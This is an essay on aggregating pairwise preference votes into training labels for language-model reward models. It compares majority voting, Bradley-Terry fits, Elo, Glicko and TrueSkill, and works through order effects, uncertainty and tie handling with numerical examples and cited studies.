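The two methods can also produce different training targets even when they agree on the order. Suppose five people compare two responses and split 3–2. Fitting all the votes preserves the 60% preference. Taking the majority first leaves a single win, which makes the score gap infinite unless the fit includes a prior. Xiao and colleagues argue that a language model that always gives the majority's answer ignores the other two people, and that giving the two answers 60% and 40% of the time would be fairer.

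When each pair gets only one vote, that vote is the majority's choice, so the two methods give the same result. Xiao and colleagues point out that RLHF normally collects one vote per pair, and use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing several standard tests from voting theory. If a response wins a majority against each of the others (a Condorcet winner), a reward model trained on one vote per pair will rank it first.

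But this result concerns the majority in the recorded votes, which may not be the majority among people. Suppose that for each pair in the example, a project asks one of the ten annotators at random. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9, also 36%. Another 24% of the time, the results form a cycle. A is therefore no more likely than B to win both comparisons, even though most of the ten annotators prefer A in each of its pairs. I would expect a network trained on many similar prompts to average over these single votes and move back towards the Borda order.

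### Broad support or a majority

The case for fitting all the votes is that it rewards broad support. Nine of the ten annotators put B first or second. Six put A first, but the other four put it last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. If a company has to give everyone the same answer, it seems reasonable to avoid the one that four in ten people like least.

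Critics have traditionally complained that this favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that language models can feel like "the safe average" partly because of this loss, even without explicit safety training.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue for majority rule in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, using an example in which five people choose between red, blue and green. The Borda rule picks red, which everyone ranks first or second, even though three of the five rank blue first. Without green, blue would beat red 3–2. They argue that a third option should not change the choice between the other two.

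The objection also applies to the ten annotators. Without C, A leads B by 6–4, and a fit to all the votes puts A first. Which of the two is labelled as preferred then depends on whether the language model happened to write C. This seems to me a serious weakness for labelling, because the candidates are usually a small sample of what the model could have written.

A defender of the Borda rule could reply that where people rank C is useful evidence. All four people who prefer B to A also rank A below C, while five of the six who prefer A to B rank B immediately after A. This may mean that the objections to A are stronger than the objections to B. Rankings can't prove that, since they don't record how large any difference is, but a majority vote ignores this evidence.

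A change in one annotator's ranking could erase either winner's lead. If one of the four annotators who ranked B, C, A moved A up to second place, A and B would tie on 13 wins each. If one of the five who ranked A, B, C swapped the first two, A and B would split 5–5 and A would lose its majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this sensitivity can carry over to the language model. When two responses are almost tied, a tiny shift in preferences can switch the trained model entirely from one to the other, unless something such as a penalty for drifting from the original model limits the change.

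The choice between the rules also depends on why annotators disagree. In one justification of the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow the logistic curve. If these assumptions hold, both rules will find the true order given enough votes, but fitting all the votes should need fewer of them because it uses the margins. Discarding minority votes is therefore least useful when they are this kind of noise.

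Majority voting is less affected than Borda by noise that falls on some pairs more than others. Suppose two long responses are hard to compare, and tired annotators start choosing between them at random. The result moves towards 50–50, which changes the win totals and may change the Borda order, but often leaves the majority the same. If the annotators instead want different things, the two rules can keep giving different answers however many votes are collected.

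A project can partly check which situation it is in by testing how well the Bradley-Terry model fits. For the ten annotators, a standard chi-squared test gives 2.7 with one degree of freedom. If the model were correct, a misfit at least that large would occur about 10% of the time (treating the 30 votes as independent, which is not quite true), so A's two narrow majorities could be due to chance. If a hundred annotators voted in the same proportions, the probability would be below one in a million. The kind of noise the model assumes would no longer be a plausible explanation, and the project would have to choose between the compromise and the majority's choice.

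## Elo: how the order of judgments changes the result

Elo processes votes one at a time, so the same votes can give different ratings if they arrive in a different order. Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and A wins by three votes to two. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A 70 Elo points ahead (400 × log₁₀ 1.5), whatever the order of the votes. If A's three wins come first, Elo puts A 11 points ahead with a K-factor of 32, but 8 points behind with a K-factor of 64. The larger K-factor would make B the chosen response, although most annotators preferred A.

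### Five votes, step by step

Each vote changes A's rating by K(S − P), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and P is A's expected score, the win probability that the current ratings give it. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Starting from equal ratings, the five votes go like this:

| Vote | Winner | A's lead, K = 32 | A's lead, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 32 | 64 |
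| 2 | A | 61 | 116 |
| 3 | A | 87 | 160 |
| 4 | B | 48 | 68 |
| 5 | B | 11 | −8 |

With K = 32, A gains 16 points from the first vote and B loses 16, because each had a 50% predicted chance of winning. By the fourth vote, A's predicted chance is 62%, so B's win changes the ratings more than the first vote did, cutting A's lead by 40 points.

The effect of an early win fades as more votes arrive. While the ratings are close, each new vote removes about 9% of the existing lead at K = 32, and about 18% at K = 64, before adding its own effect. If the last vote has a weight of 1, the five votes at K = 32 have weights of roughly 0.68, 0.75, 0.82, 0.91 and 1. A's wins in the first three votes add up to 2.25 and B's wins in the last two add up to 1.91, so A stays ahead. At K = 64, the totals are 1.65 for A and 1.82 for B, so B finishes ahead.

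This is the worst order for A. The five votes can arrive in ten different orders. At K = 64, A finishes ahead in the other nine, by as much as 95 points when B's wins come first. At K = 32, A finishes ahead in all ten, by 11 to 42 points.

### One gradient step per vote

Elo and Bradley-Terry disagree here even though they use the same loss. When A wins, the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(r_A − r_B), and its slope with respect to A's score is −(1 − σ(r_A − r_B)). Gradient descent moves the score a small step η against the slope:

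$$r_A \leftarrow r_A + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

One unit of score is 174 Elo points, so multiplying both sides by 174 gives Elo's update for a win. The K-factor is then K = 174η, where η is the step size, so a K-factor of 32 corresponds to a step size of 0.18. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes K as a learning rate, which one can tune by testing predictions on held-out results.

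*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that the Elo update is exactly a gradient step only with the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Arpad Elo first used, the update only approximates a gradient step.

A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts the scores until the slopes from all the votes cancel out. Elo adjusts them once for each vote and doesn't revisit it. Suppose the ratings already have the Bradley-Terry gap of 70 points, so that A's expected score is 0.6. At K = 32, another win for A raises the lead by 26 points, and a win for B lowers it by 38. Three wins for A and two for B roughly balance, but any one of those votes alone would move the ratings away from the 70-point gap.

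Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) study Elo on results generated by a Bradley-Terry model in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*. They find that with a fixed K, the ratings never converge to fixed values, however many votes arrive. The ratings settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation around averages that are slightly off the true ratings. The bounds on both the fluctuation and the error in the averages shrink as K gets smaller.

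Szczecinski estimates that the gap between two settled ratings fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √(174K), which is 75 points at K = 32. A lead of that size gives about 84% confidence that the higher-rated player is better. Reducing K makes the ratings steadier but slower to settle. At K = 32, a player needs roughly 43 to 65 matches for the average rating to settle, and twice as many at K = 16. A response in InstructGPT's data had only three to eight comparisons, so its Elo rating would still depend heavily on its starting value.

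The same formulas show that Elo with a fixed K loses evidence as votes accumulate. For two closely matched responses, the rating gap from Elo at K = 32 is about as precise as one from a Bradley-Terry fit to 22 votes, even if Elo has processed a thousand votes.

### Why chess gives recent games more weight

Giving old results less weight is useful in chess. A teenager who lost most games two years ago may now be a strong player, and a rating that counted every game equally would take too long to reflect the improvement.

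Federations choose K with this in mind. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) uses a larger K for players whose strength is likely to change fastest. Under FIDE's rating regulations (2023), applied since March 2024, new players have K = 40 until they have completed 30 games, and players under 18 keep K = 40 while their rating is below 2300. Most others have K = 20, and those who have ever reached 2400 have K = 10.

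FIDE also limits the effect of order. It compares a player's total score over a month with the score expected from the ratings at the start of that month, so the order of games within the month doesn't matter. Under this method, the five votes in any order would put A ahead by 32 points at K = 32, or 64 points at K = 64.

The ratings are too noisy to separate the best players. By Szczecinski's formula, when K = 10, a player must lead another by about 42 points for 84% confidence that the higher-rated player is better. He notes that neighbours in the world's top 20 were less than 20 points apart in March 2026.

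Unlike a player's skill, a written response doesn't change over time, so there is normally no reason to give earlier votes less weight than later ones.

### When order carries information

Annotators may judge the same text differently over time. If a project revises its guidelines halfway through, the earlier votes reflect the old criteria. Suppose A is longer than B, and after the third vote the project tells annotators to prefer shorter answers. B's two late wins are then the relevant votes because they follow the new guidelines. Elo at K = 64 puts B first, in line with those guidelines, while Elo at K = 32 still puts A first. Neither setting accounts for when the guidelines changed. It would be safer to record the date of each vote and either leave votes cast before the change out of the fit or give them less weight.

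If fatigue makes annotators careless towards the end of a session, the latest votes are the least reliable, but Elo gives them the most weight. The case where annotators improve with practice is closer to chess, since a new annotator's later votes may well be better. But Elo uses the order in which votes on a response arrive, regardless of each annotator's experience, so the last vote could come from someone on their first day.

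There is good evidence that judges change over time, though the change may not affect their preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, and voters didn't know which models they were judging. On the same pairs, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. It also rose among the same voters, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase.

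In 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The voters had become harder to please without changing which model they preferred. That suggests old votes remain usable for preference labels, at least when nobody has changed the instructions. (Arena's visitors have no guidelines to follow, so the study can't show what happens when guidelines change.)

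The drift could still affect ratings if a project counts "both are bad" as a tie. Chen and colleagues found that the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, so later votes would pull the ratings closer together. Elo would give those votes more weight, so it would tend to show smaller gaps between ratings than a fit to the whole record.

### A thousand games in a different order

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, tested how much the order of games affects language models' Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 games between two models and set the better model's chance of winning each game at 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6. They then shuffled the order of the results and recalculated the ratings from a starting value of 1400. They compared the ratings from a single order with the average over 100 shuffles, at K-factors of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

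At a win rate of 0.6, the ratings were highly stable. Near 0.5, a single order of judgments often put the wrong model ahead, and a higher K made this worse. Averaging over 100 shuffles gave stable ratings that matched the preset win rates, and using up to 10,000 shuffles added little.

Szczecinski's formulas help explain this pattern. A win rate of 0.51 corresponds to a true gap of 7 Elo points, but the estimated gap at K = 32 fluctuates with a standard deviation of 75, so a single run would end with the wrong model ahead about 46% of the time. At a win rate of 0.6, the true gap is 70 points and the chance of a wrong order falls to about 17%. That still seems high, given that a project could get the label right by counting the wins.

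Boubdir and colleagues also checked real human judgments on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL by 64% to 36%, and the two models' ratings stayed consistent across different K-factors and numbers of shuffles. Two versions of Dolly split 51% to 49%. Their ratings were volatile when computed from a single order of judgments, but stable with 100 shuffles and a fairly small K.

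Shuffling can't correct for luck in the votes. When two models play 1,000 games and the stronger one's true win rate is 0.51, the weaker one wins more games about a quarter of the time. In those cases a Bradley-Terry fit would also rank the weaker model first.

The experiments rated whole models, but the paper notes that people can also use Elo to rank models' outputs for preference training. Close contests are likely to be common in that setting because the responses to a prompt often come from the same model.

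### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using Elo

Chatbot Arena launched in 2023 with ordinary Elo updates, and its operators soon noticed that the ratings varied considerably. They tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable but still let new models climb quickly. They eventually averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes.

In December 2023, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry. It gave two main reasons in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*. Elo suits chess partly because players around the world can update their ratings without a central record of every game, but Arena already had the full record. Also, most of the models on Arena didn't change, so there was no reason to favour recent votes, as Elo does.

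The change hardly affected the leaderboard's order, because the average ratings from the shuffled Elo runs were very close to the Bradley-Terry ratings. The confidence intervals improved more. The intervals from shuffled Elo had been too wide because they included the variation caused by order as well as the uncertainty in the votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise say that Bradley-Terry scores are better for statistical estimation.

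The new method required each model to stay the same, so LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, which it had been combining. The March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a 49-point gap that a single rating would have hidden.

Arena still uses Bradley-Terry in 2026. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement describes its open-source package, which adds terms for features such as answer style. The fit also reweights votes to correct for how often Arena chooses each model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (May 2026) reports further terms to correct for biases in votes from a new source, including a bias towards the answer on the left.

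A Bradley-Terry leaderboard can also leave out old votes. According to the changelog, in July 2026 Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from July 1 onwards, without giving a reason. A labelling project could use the same method when its guidelines change, choosing the cut-off date itself, whereas Elo's K-factor discounts old votes gradually whether or not anything has changed.

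Arena has still used online updates in a project that jointly rates models, target phrases and players. According to Arena, the online score "never converges", which is both a benefit and a drawback because the score can follow real changes but can't settle on a fixed answer.

### Averaging, shrinking K and repeating the votes

Someone who wants to keep Elo can reduce the effect of order in several ways. The table applies some of them to the five votes.

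| Method | A's lead, K = 32 | A's lead, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, A's wins first | 11 | −8 |
| One pass, averaged over all ten orders | 27 | 45 |
| Many passes, A's wins first, lead at the end of a pass | 30 | −13 |
| The same passes, lead averaged over every vote | 71 | 72 |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 70 | 70 |

Averaging over orders puts A first at both K-factors. Boubdir and colleagues recommend at least 100 shuffles, though with five votes we can easily use every possible order. A's average lead is still well below 70, because the ratings start equal and five updates are too few to separate them fully. This shortfall had almost disappeared in Arena's much longer record.

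Elo's rating gaps can be smaller than Bradley-Terry's without being worse. If A wins all five votes, a Bradley-Terry fit without a prior gives an infinite gap, while one pass of Elo at K = 32 gives 134 points. Starting every response at the same rating and stopping after one pass works somewhat like a prior.

Shrinking K also removes the effect of order, but it can leave the ratings close to where they started. With K = 1, one pass over the five votes puts A about 1 point ahead in any order. When K is very small, every expected score stays near 0.5, so each response's rating changes by about K × (its wins minus half the votes it appears in). If annotators compare every pair equally often, this ranks the responses by total wins, as Bradley-Terry does.

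When some pairs of models never play each other, a small K can rank models in the wrong order. In another simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, but A never played C. At K = 1, even after 100 shuffles, C had a higher average rating (1361) than B (1343), because B had lost points to A and C's rating hadn't fallen enough to reflect its results against B. At K = 16, the averages were in the right order. Boubdir and colleagues also concluded that K = 1 was too slow.

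When the record is long, one compromise is to start with a large K and reduce it gradually. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) tests this on Arena data and finds much smoother ratings. The predicted win rates still become unbiased, but more slowly than with a fixed K. A single prompt rarely has enough votes for this to work in one pass.

Going through the votes repeatedly solves the shortage of updates, but their order still affects the result if K stays large. At K = 64, with A's wins first in every pass, B is 8 points ahead after the first pass, and its end-of-pass lead settles at 13 points after several more. During each pass, A overtakes B and then falls behind again. Averaging the rating difference over all the votes puts A 72 points ahead, close to the Bradley-Terry answer. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove more generally that, when matches are random, Elo ratings averaged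 over time come close to the true Bradley-Terry ratings if the step size is small enough and there are enough matches.

Using a small K with repeated passes works too. At K = 1, about 400 passes over the five votes leave A 69 points ahead. It is much faster to add up the corrections from all the votes before changing any rating, as FIDE does each month. At K = 64, the first such pass puts A 64 points ahead and the second brings the lead to 70. Repeating these combined updates is ordinary gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) describes Elo as a shortcut that takes one step using only the latest result, whereas the full method repeats its steps until the ratings stop changing.

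Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, fit all the results at once by maximum likelihood instead of updating the ratings after each judgment. The order of judgments therefore doesn't affect the ratings in this version, called m-ELO. Their full method, am-ELO, also estimates how reliable each annotator is, which requires a record of who cast each vote.

A project that already has all its votes has little reason to fix Elo's order dependence for labelling, because it can run a Bradley-Terry fit in a fraction of a second. TrueSkill wouldn't necessarily help, since it also usually processes results in sequence. Elo's speed is more useful while votes are still coming in. A project could use Elo to choose the next pair to judge, then fit all the votes together before making any labels.

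## Glicko and TrueSkill: what uncertainty does to the choice

Glicko and TrueSkill track how uncertain each rating is, which Elo does not. The uncertainty controls how far each vote moves a rating. A project can also use it in the final ranking, by ordering responses by a cautious estimate instead of the rating itself.

Suppose response X won its only comparison and response Y won six of ten. Glicko rates X higher, at 1662 against 1585, so X would be the chosen response. But X's rating is much less certain, so ranking by the low end of each rating's plausible range would make Y the chosen response.

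### Glicko's update

A new player in Glicko starts at 1500 with a rating deviation (RD) of 350. The RD is the standard deviation of the rating, so the player's true strength should lie within two RDs of the rating about 95% of the time. The chess site Lichess gives the example of a player rated 1850 with an RD of 50, whose range is 1750 to 1950.

Glicko groups games into rating periods and treats all the games in a period as simultaneous. For each opponent j, it calculates a discount that depends on how uncertain that opponent's rating is:

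$$g(RD_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}, \qquad q = \frac{\ln 10}{400} \approx 0.00576$$

The discount is 1 for an opponent whose strength is known exactly, 0.95 at an RD of 100 and 0.67 at an RD of 350. It shrinks the rating gap in the formula for the expected score:

$$P_j = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-g(RD_j)(r - r_j)/400}}$$

The new RD and the new rating are then

$$\frac{1}{RD'^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)^2 P_j(1 - P_j)$$

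$$r' = r + q\,RD'^2 \sum_j g(RD_j)(S_j - P_j)$$

The RD formula adds up the information from each game, which is greatest when the result was hard to predict and the opponent's rating is precise. The rating formula uses Elo's correction, S − P, but replaces the fixed K-factor with one that shrinks as the RD falls.

Between periods, the RD grows again. *glicko boost*, which describes a later variant, gives the original rule: the new RD is √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350. The constant c reflects how much a player's strength might change in one period. For correspondence chess, ICCF (2025) sets c at 25 and stops this growth at 120, so a player with an RD of 50 who stops playing reaches that limit after 20 periods.

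Because a response's text doesn't change, c should be 0 for labelling. With c = 35, Y's RD would grow from 149 to 216 over 20 periods without a vote. The low end of its range would fall from 1288 to 1153, and Y could lose its place to a response whose only advantage was more recent votes.

### One win against six out of ten

To calculate the ratings for X and Y, we start every response at 1500 with an RD of 350 and put all the results in one period. Every expected score is then 0.5, and every opponent has a discount of 0.67.

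| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 1 of 1 | 6 of 10 |
| Wins above expectation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rating points per extra win | 324 | 85 |
| New rating | 1662 | 1585 |
| New RD | 290 | 149 |
| Rating minus two RD | 1082 | 1288 |

Y beat expectations by more than X did. If Elo processed the same votes together at K = 32, it would put Y ahead by 1532 to 1516. Glicko puts X ahead because X's rating is so uncertain that each extra win moves it nearly four times as far as it would move Y's.

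That result depends on the starting RD. In chess, a new player could be a beginner or a master, so 350 is a sensible starting value. For responses to one prompt, 350 implies that two responses typically differ by about 500 points, and that people would prefer the better one around 95% of the time. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers suggests a typical gap nearer 280 points. If the starting RD is below about 133, Y has both the higher rating and the higher lower bound. A project that copies Glicko's default from chess may give too much credit to a single win.

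### When to rank by a lower bound

Subtracting two RDs is a convention. Any multiple above 0.54 puts Y first, so the exact multiple matters much less here than whether to subtract at all.

If the starting assumptions are right, X is still the better guess for the label on this pair. The ratings differ by 77 points, and the standard deviation of that difference is about 326, which gives X a 59% chance of being the better response. The lower bound is useful instead for finding a response that is very likely to be good.

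Herbrich and colleagues designed TrueSkill's leaderboards to keep newcomers with a few lucky wins away from the top. The leaderboards rank players by their mean minus three standard deviations, so a new player starts at 0. A project that keeps only the best of many responses similarly risks choosing one that won a few comparisons by luck, especially if its starting RD is too large.

The lower bound works badly for choosing the rejected response. Suppose W has won two of ten comparisons and nobody has judged V. W has a rating of 1245 and a range from 947 to 1542, while V has a rating of 1500 and a range from 800 to 2200. V has the lowest lower bound, so this rule would label it as rejected even though it has never lost a comparison. A project that wants a response that is very likely to be bad can choose the one with the lowest upper bound, which is W.

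If all responses start with equal ratings and have the same number of comparisons in a single period, their RDs are equal, and ranking by the lower bound gives the same order as ranking by the rating. That order follows the number of wins, so it is again the Borda order. The RD here also doesn't reflect whether annotators agreed, so Y's RD would be 149 whether it had won five of its ten comparisons or all ten.

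### Glicko-2 and changing players

Glicko-2 replaces the constant c with a separate volatility for each player, which measures how erratic that player's results are. According to Glickman, results that don't fit a player's rating may mean the player's skill has suddenly changed. Glicko-2 responds with larger rating changes, and a run of such results also increases the uncertainty. Once results become consistent, the rating settles again. A new player's volatility adds the equivalent of about 10 rating points of uncertainty per period, and another constant limits how quickly the volatility can change.

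A player can exploit this by deliberately losing a series of games, which can raise their volatility so that they gain more than usual from each later win. Xbox players found simpler ways to influence their TrueSkill ratings. Herbrich and colleagues report that some stopped playing to protect a good rating, while others chose their opponents carefully or cheated.

Volatility is unsuitable for rating responses, even though a response can't lose on purpose. If a response keeps getting unexpected results, the likely causes are disagreement among annotators or poor estimates of its opponents. Glicko-2 would treat those results as a sign that the text may have changed and would increase the response's RD. The larger RD would let the next votes move the rating further, which gives more influence to whoever votes last without resolving the dispute.

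Glicko-2 also needs more data than most prompts have. The documentation for the glicko2.js package quotes Glickman's advice that players should average at least 10 to 15 games per rating period. InstructGPT's responses each appeared in at most eight comparisons.

### TrueSkill's update

TrueSkill represents uncertainty about each response's quality as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (With a subscript, σ means this standard deviation, not the logistic function.) It models a response's performance in a comparison as its quality plus random noise with standard deviation β. A response wins if its performance exceeds the other's by more than a draw margin ε, and otherwise the two tie. In games, the noise represents variation in a player's performance, but a response's text is fixed, so here the noise has to represent variation in the annotators' judgments.

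Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, write out the update for two items. When i beats j, the new values (marked with a prime) are

$$\mu_i' = \mu_i + \frac{v\,\sigma_i^2}{c}, \qquad \mu_j' = \mu_j - \frac{v\,\sigma_j^2}{c}, \qquad (\sigma_i')^2 = \sigma_i^2 - \frac{w\,\sigma_i^4}{c^2}$$

and the same formula reduces σⱼ². Here c² = 2β² + σᵢ² + σⱼ², which combines the noise with the uncertainty about both responses. (This c has nothing to do with Glicko's.) The other two terms are

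$$v = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w = v(v + t), \qquad t = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j - \varepsilon}{c}$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The more surprising the win, the larger v is and the further the means move. Since w lies between 0 and 1, every result reduces the uncertainty, even one that contradicts all the earlier results. The game version adds a little uncertainty before each match because players change, but a project rating fixed responses can leave that out.

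On Xbox Live, a new player has μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, with β set to 4.17. If X starts with these values and beats another new response, its mean rises to 29.2 and its standard deviation falls to 7.2, ignoring ties. Its mean minus three standard deviations rises from 0 to 7.6. A true lead of β means a 76% chance of winning when ties are impossible. (Sakaguchi and Van Durme give 80%, as does *Skill Issues*, but the formula gives 76%.)

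After a win, the exact updated belief about a response's score is no longer a normal curve. TrueSkill replaces it with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance, and starts the next comparison from that curve. It also treats the two responses' scores as independent, although a vote between the responses mostly gives information about the gap between their scores.

### Both systems still depend on order

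The order of votes on fixed responses affects TrueSkill's ratings only because TrueSkill approximates the exact posterior. The effect can be large when a few responses are compared repeatedly. If A wins three of five votes against B, Elo at K = 32 rates A higher whatever the order of the votes, but Glicko and TrueSkill do not always do so, at least with their default starting values.

| Order of votes | A's lead in Glicko, one vote per period | A's lead in TrueSkill |
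|---|---|---|
| A's three wins, then B's two | −161 | −3.9 |
| B's two wins, then A's three | 311 | 7.8 |

TrueSkill uses different units, and these figures assume no ties and no added uncertainty between votes. If A's wins come first, both systems would label B as chosen. An exact calculation under TrueSkill's assumptions puts A about 1.5 ahead, whatever the order of the votes.

In Glicko, A's second and third wins are fairly predictable, so they provide little information, and both RDs are still 243 after three votes. Because B's first win is then a large surprise and the RDs are still high, it shifts each rating by more than 220 points.

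If all five votes go in one Glicko period, their order doesn't affect the ratings, and A leads by 144 points. But every opponent keeps its starting rating throughout the period, so a win over the best response counts the same as a win over the worst. Using several periods takes opponents' strength into account, but the ratings then depend on which votes fall in which period.

TrueSkill's ranking depends on the order in which it processes the comparisons, so Schumacher, Frishkoff and colleagues (2016) averaged the ranking over 50 runs in *Predicting the Relative Difficulty of Single Sentences With and Without Surrounding Context*. They asked crowdworkers which of two sentences was harder to read, and paired each sentence with five others. Seven workers judged each pair in each of the two display orders, giving 4,200 judgments for sentences shown alone and 4,200 for the same sentences shown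 within a passage.

Fitting all the judgments together would have avoided the repeated runs. Whole-History Rating (Coulom, 2008), developed for the board game Go, does this even for players whose strength changes. It estimates all players' ratings over time together, and predicted results better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill in Coulom's experiments. For items that never change, this kind of joint fit becomes a Bradley-Terry fit with a prior.

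*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches to score the emotions in videos. It uses TrueSkill-style updates only to help choose which videos to compare next, and periodically refits all the scores to the full set of judgments.

### Half a win, a margin or nothing

A preference label has no way to record a tie, so a project has to decide what a tie does to the ratings. Elo and Glicko count it as half a win for each side. TrueSkill uses its draw margin, and Gao and colleagues add a similar margin δ to the Bradley-Terry model, following a 1967 formula by Rao and Kupper:

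$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_i - r_j - \delta), \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \sigma(r_j - r_i - \delta)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. The simplest choice is to drop tied pairs. Suppose ten annotators compare A and B, and three prefer A, one prefers B and six call it a tie. Fitting these votes gives A the following lead, converted to Elo points:

| Treatment of ties | A's lead |
|---|---|
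| Half a win each | 70 |
| Fitted tie margin | 117 |
| Dropped | 191 |

All three ways of handling ties put A first, but with more responses the choice between them can change the order. Suppose M and N each meet the same opponent ten times. M wins four and ties six, while N wins eight and loses two. Counting each tie as half a win puts N first, with 80% against M's 70%, and fitting a tie margin also puts N first. Dropping the ties puts M first, because it has four wins and no losses.

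The systems also differ in how much information they get from a tie. When two responses with equal ratings tie, Elo changes nothing. Glicko leaves the ratings unchanged but reduces both RDs by as much as a win would. TrueSkill reduces its uncertainty more than it would after a win, because a tie implies that the two performances were very close. With a 10% tie rate, a tie between two new responses cuts σ from 8.33 to 6.46, while a win cuts it to 7.17.

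This helps only if a tie means that the two are close in quality. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on three sets of votes on AI models, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. They went through each set in time order, predicting every result, including ties, before updating the ratings. They then repeated this without updating after ties.

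Ignoring ties improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the questions in 3,000 comparisons. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the models' ratings was almost unrelated to ties, though the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps tied slightly less often. A strong model and a weak one may both answer an easy factual question correctly, so a tie on such a question provides little evidence that the models are equally good.

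They suggest that Elo gained most from ignoring ties because it doesn't model uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the online Bradley-Terry system doesn't model uncertainty either. Its update is the same as Elo's in different units, except that it counts a tie as both a win and a loss. Yet its accuracy was close to that of Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, while Elo was a median of 3.6 percentage points behind the other systems. Elo's step size may well account for much of that gap.

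The argument for ignoring ties is weaker when a project rates responses to a single prompt. If two models both answer an easy question correctly, the answers may be equally good even if one model is better overall. The question's difficulty is the same for every pair, so it can't explain why A tied with B but beat C. Half-wins or a tie margin therefore seem more suitable than dropping ties, provided that annotators mean "equally good" when they choose a tie. Schumacher and colleagues also counted "I don't know or can't decide" as a draw, which mixes equality with confusion, but this made little difference because only about 2% of answers were of this kind.

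### How much uncertainty helped in games

Evidence from games suggests that tracking uncertainty improves predictions modestly. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on test matches from the shooting game Halo 2. In one-on-one games, the closest case to choosing between two responses, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%.

The difference was much larger on games that one of the systems rated as close. Elo was wrong on 40.6% of the games that TrueSkill rated as most evenly matched, while TrueSkill was wrong on only 30.8% of those that Elo rated as most evenly matched. Many games between players with similar Elo ratings were therefore fairly predictable. In labelling, similar Elo ratings may likewise miss a real difference that could have been detected from the votes.

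*Skill Issues* tested the systems on 9,929 professional Counter-Strike matches. It presented the matches out of time order, so the test didn't reward a system for following changes in skill. That makes it more relevant to fixed responses than most sports data is. Each team also had only about one to four training matches, which is about as much evidence as a response might have.

| System | Accuracy after 500 random matches | Accuracy after 2,000 |
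|---|---|---|
| Share of matches won | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| Elo | 59.3% | 62.3% |
| TrueSkill | 59.1% | 62.2% |
| Glicko-2 | 60.1% | 62.6% |

These are averages over 100 runs, and in a single run any two of the systems could perform about equally well. Glicko-2's advantage was largest with the least data, as one would expect if tracking uncertainty helps, but even then it was only about one percentage point over counting the share of wins.

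TrueSkill's settings mattered more than the choice of system. The accuracy of its team ratings varied by 7.5 percentage points when its starting uncertainty, noise and drift were changed by up to a factor of ten in each direction. The worst results came from combining high starting uncertainty with low noise, which makes the ratings react too strongly to a few results. The default settings were close to the best for Counter-Strike, but rating responses to a prompt could require different ones.

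According to *Skill Issues*, Microsoft's TrueSkill 2 (2018) improved on TrueSkill by considering a player's experience, individual performance within the match, tendency to quit and skill in other game modes, as well as wins and losses. Microsoft reported that accuracy in predicting Halo 5 matches rose from 52% to 68%. These additions don't carry over to labelling, because responses have no experience or tendency to quit.

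### Keeping the uncertainty in the training data

An ordinary preference label discards the uncertainty that Glicko or TrueSkill recorded. If X is labelled as chosen over Y, the reward model gets the same training signal whether X's rating rests on a few votes or a thousand. Ranking by a lower bound on the rating can change which response is chosen, but the resulting label still omits the uncertainty.

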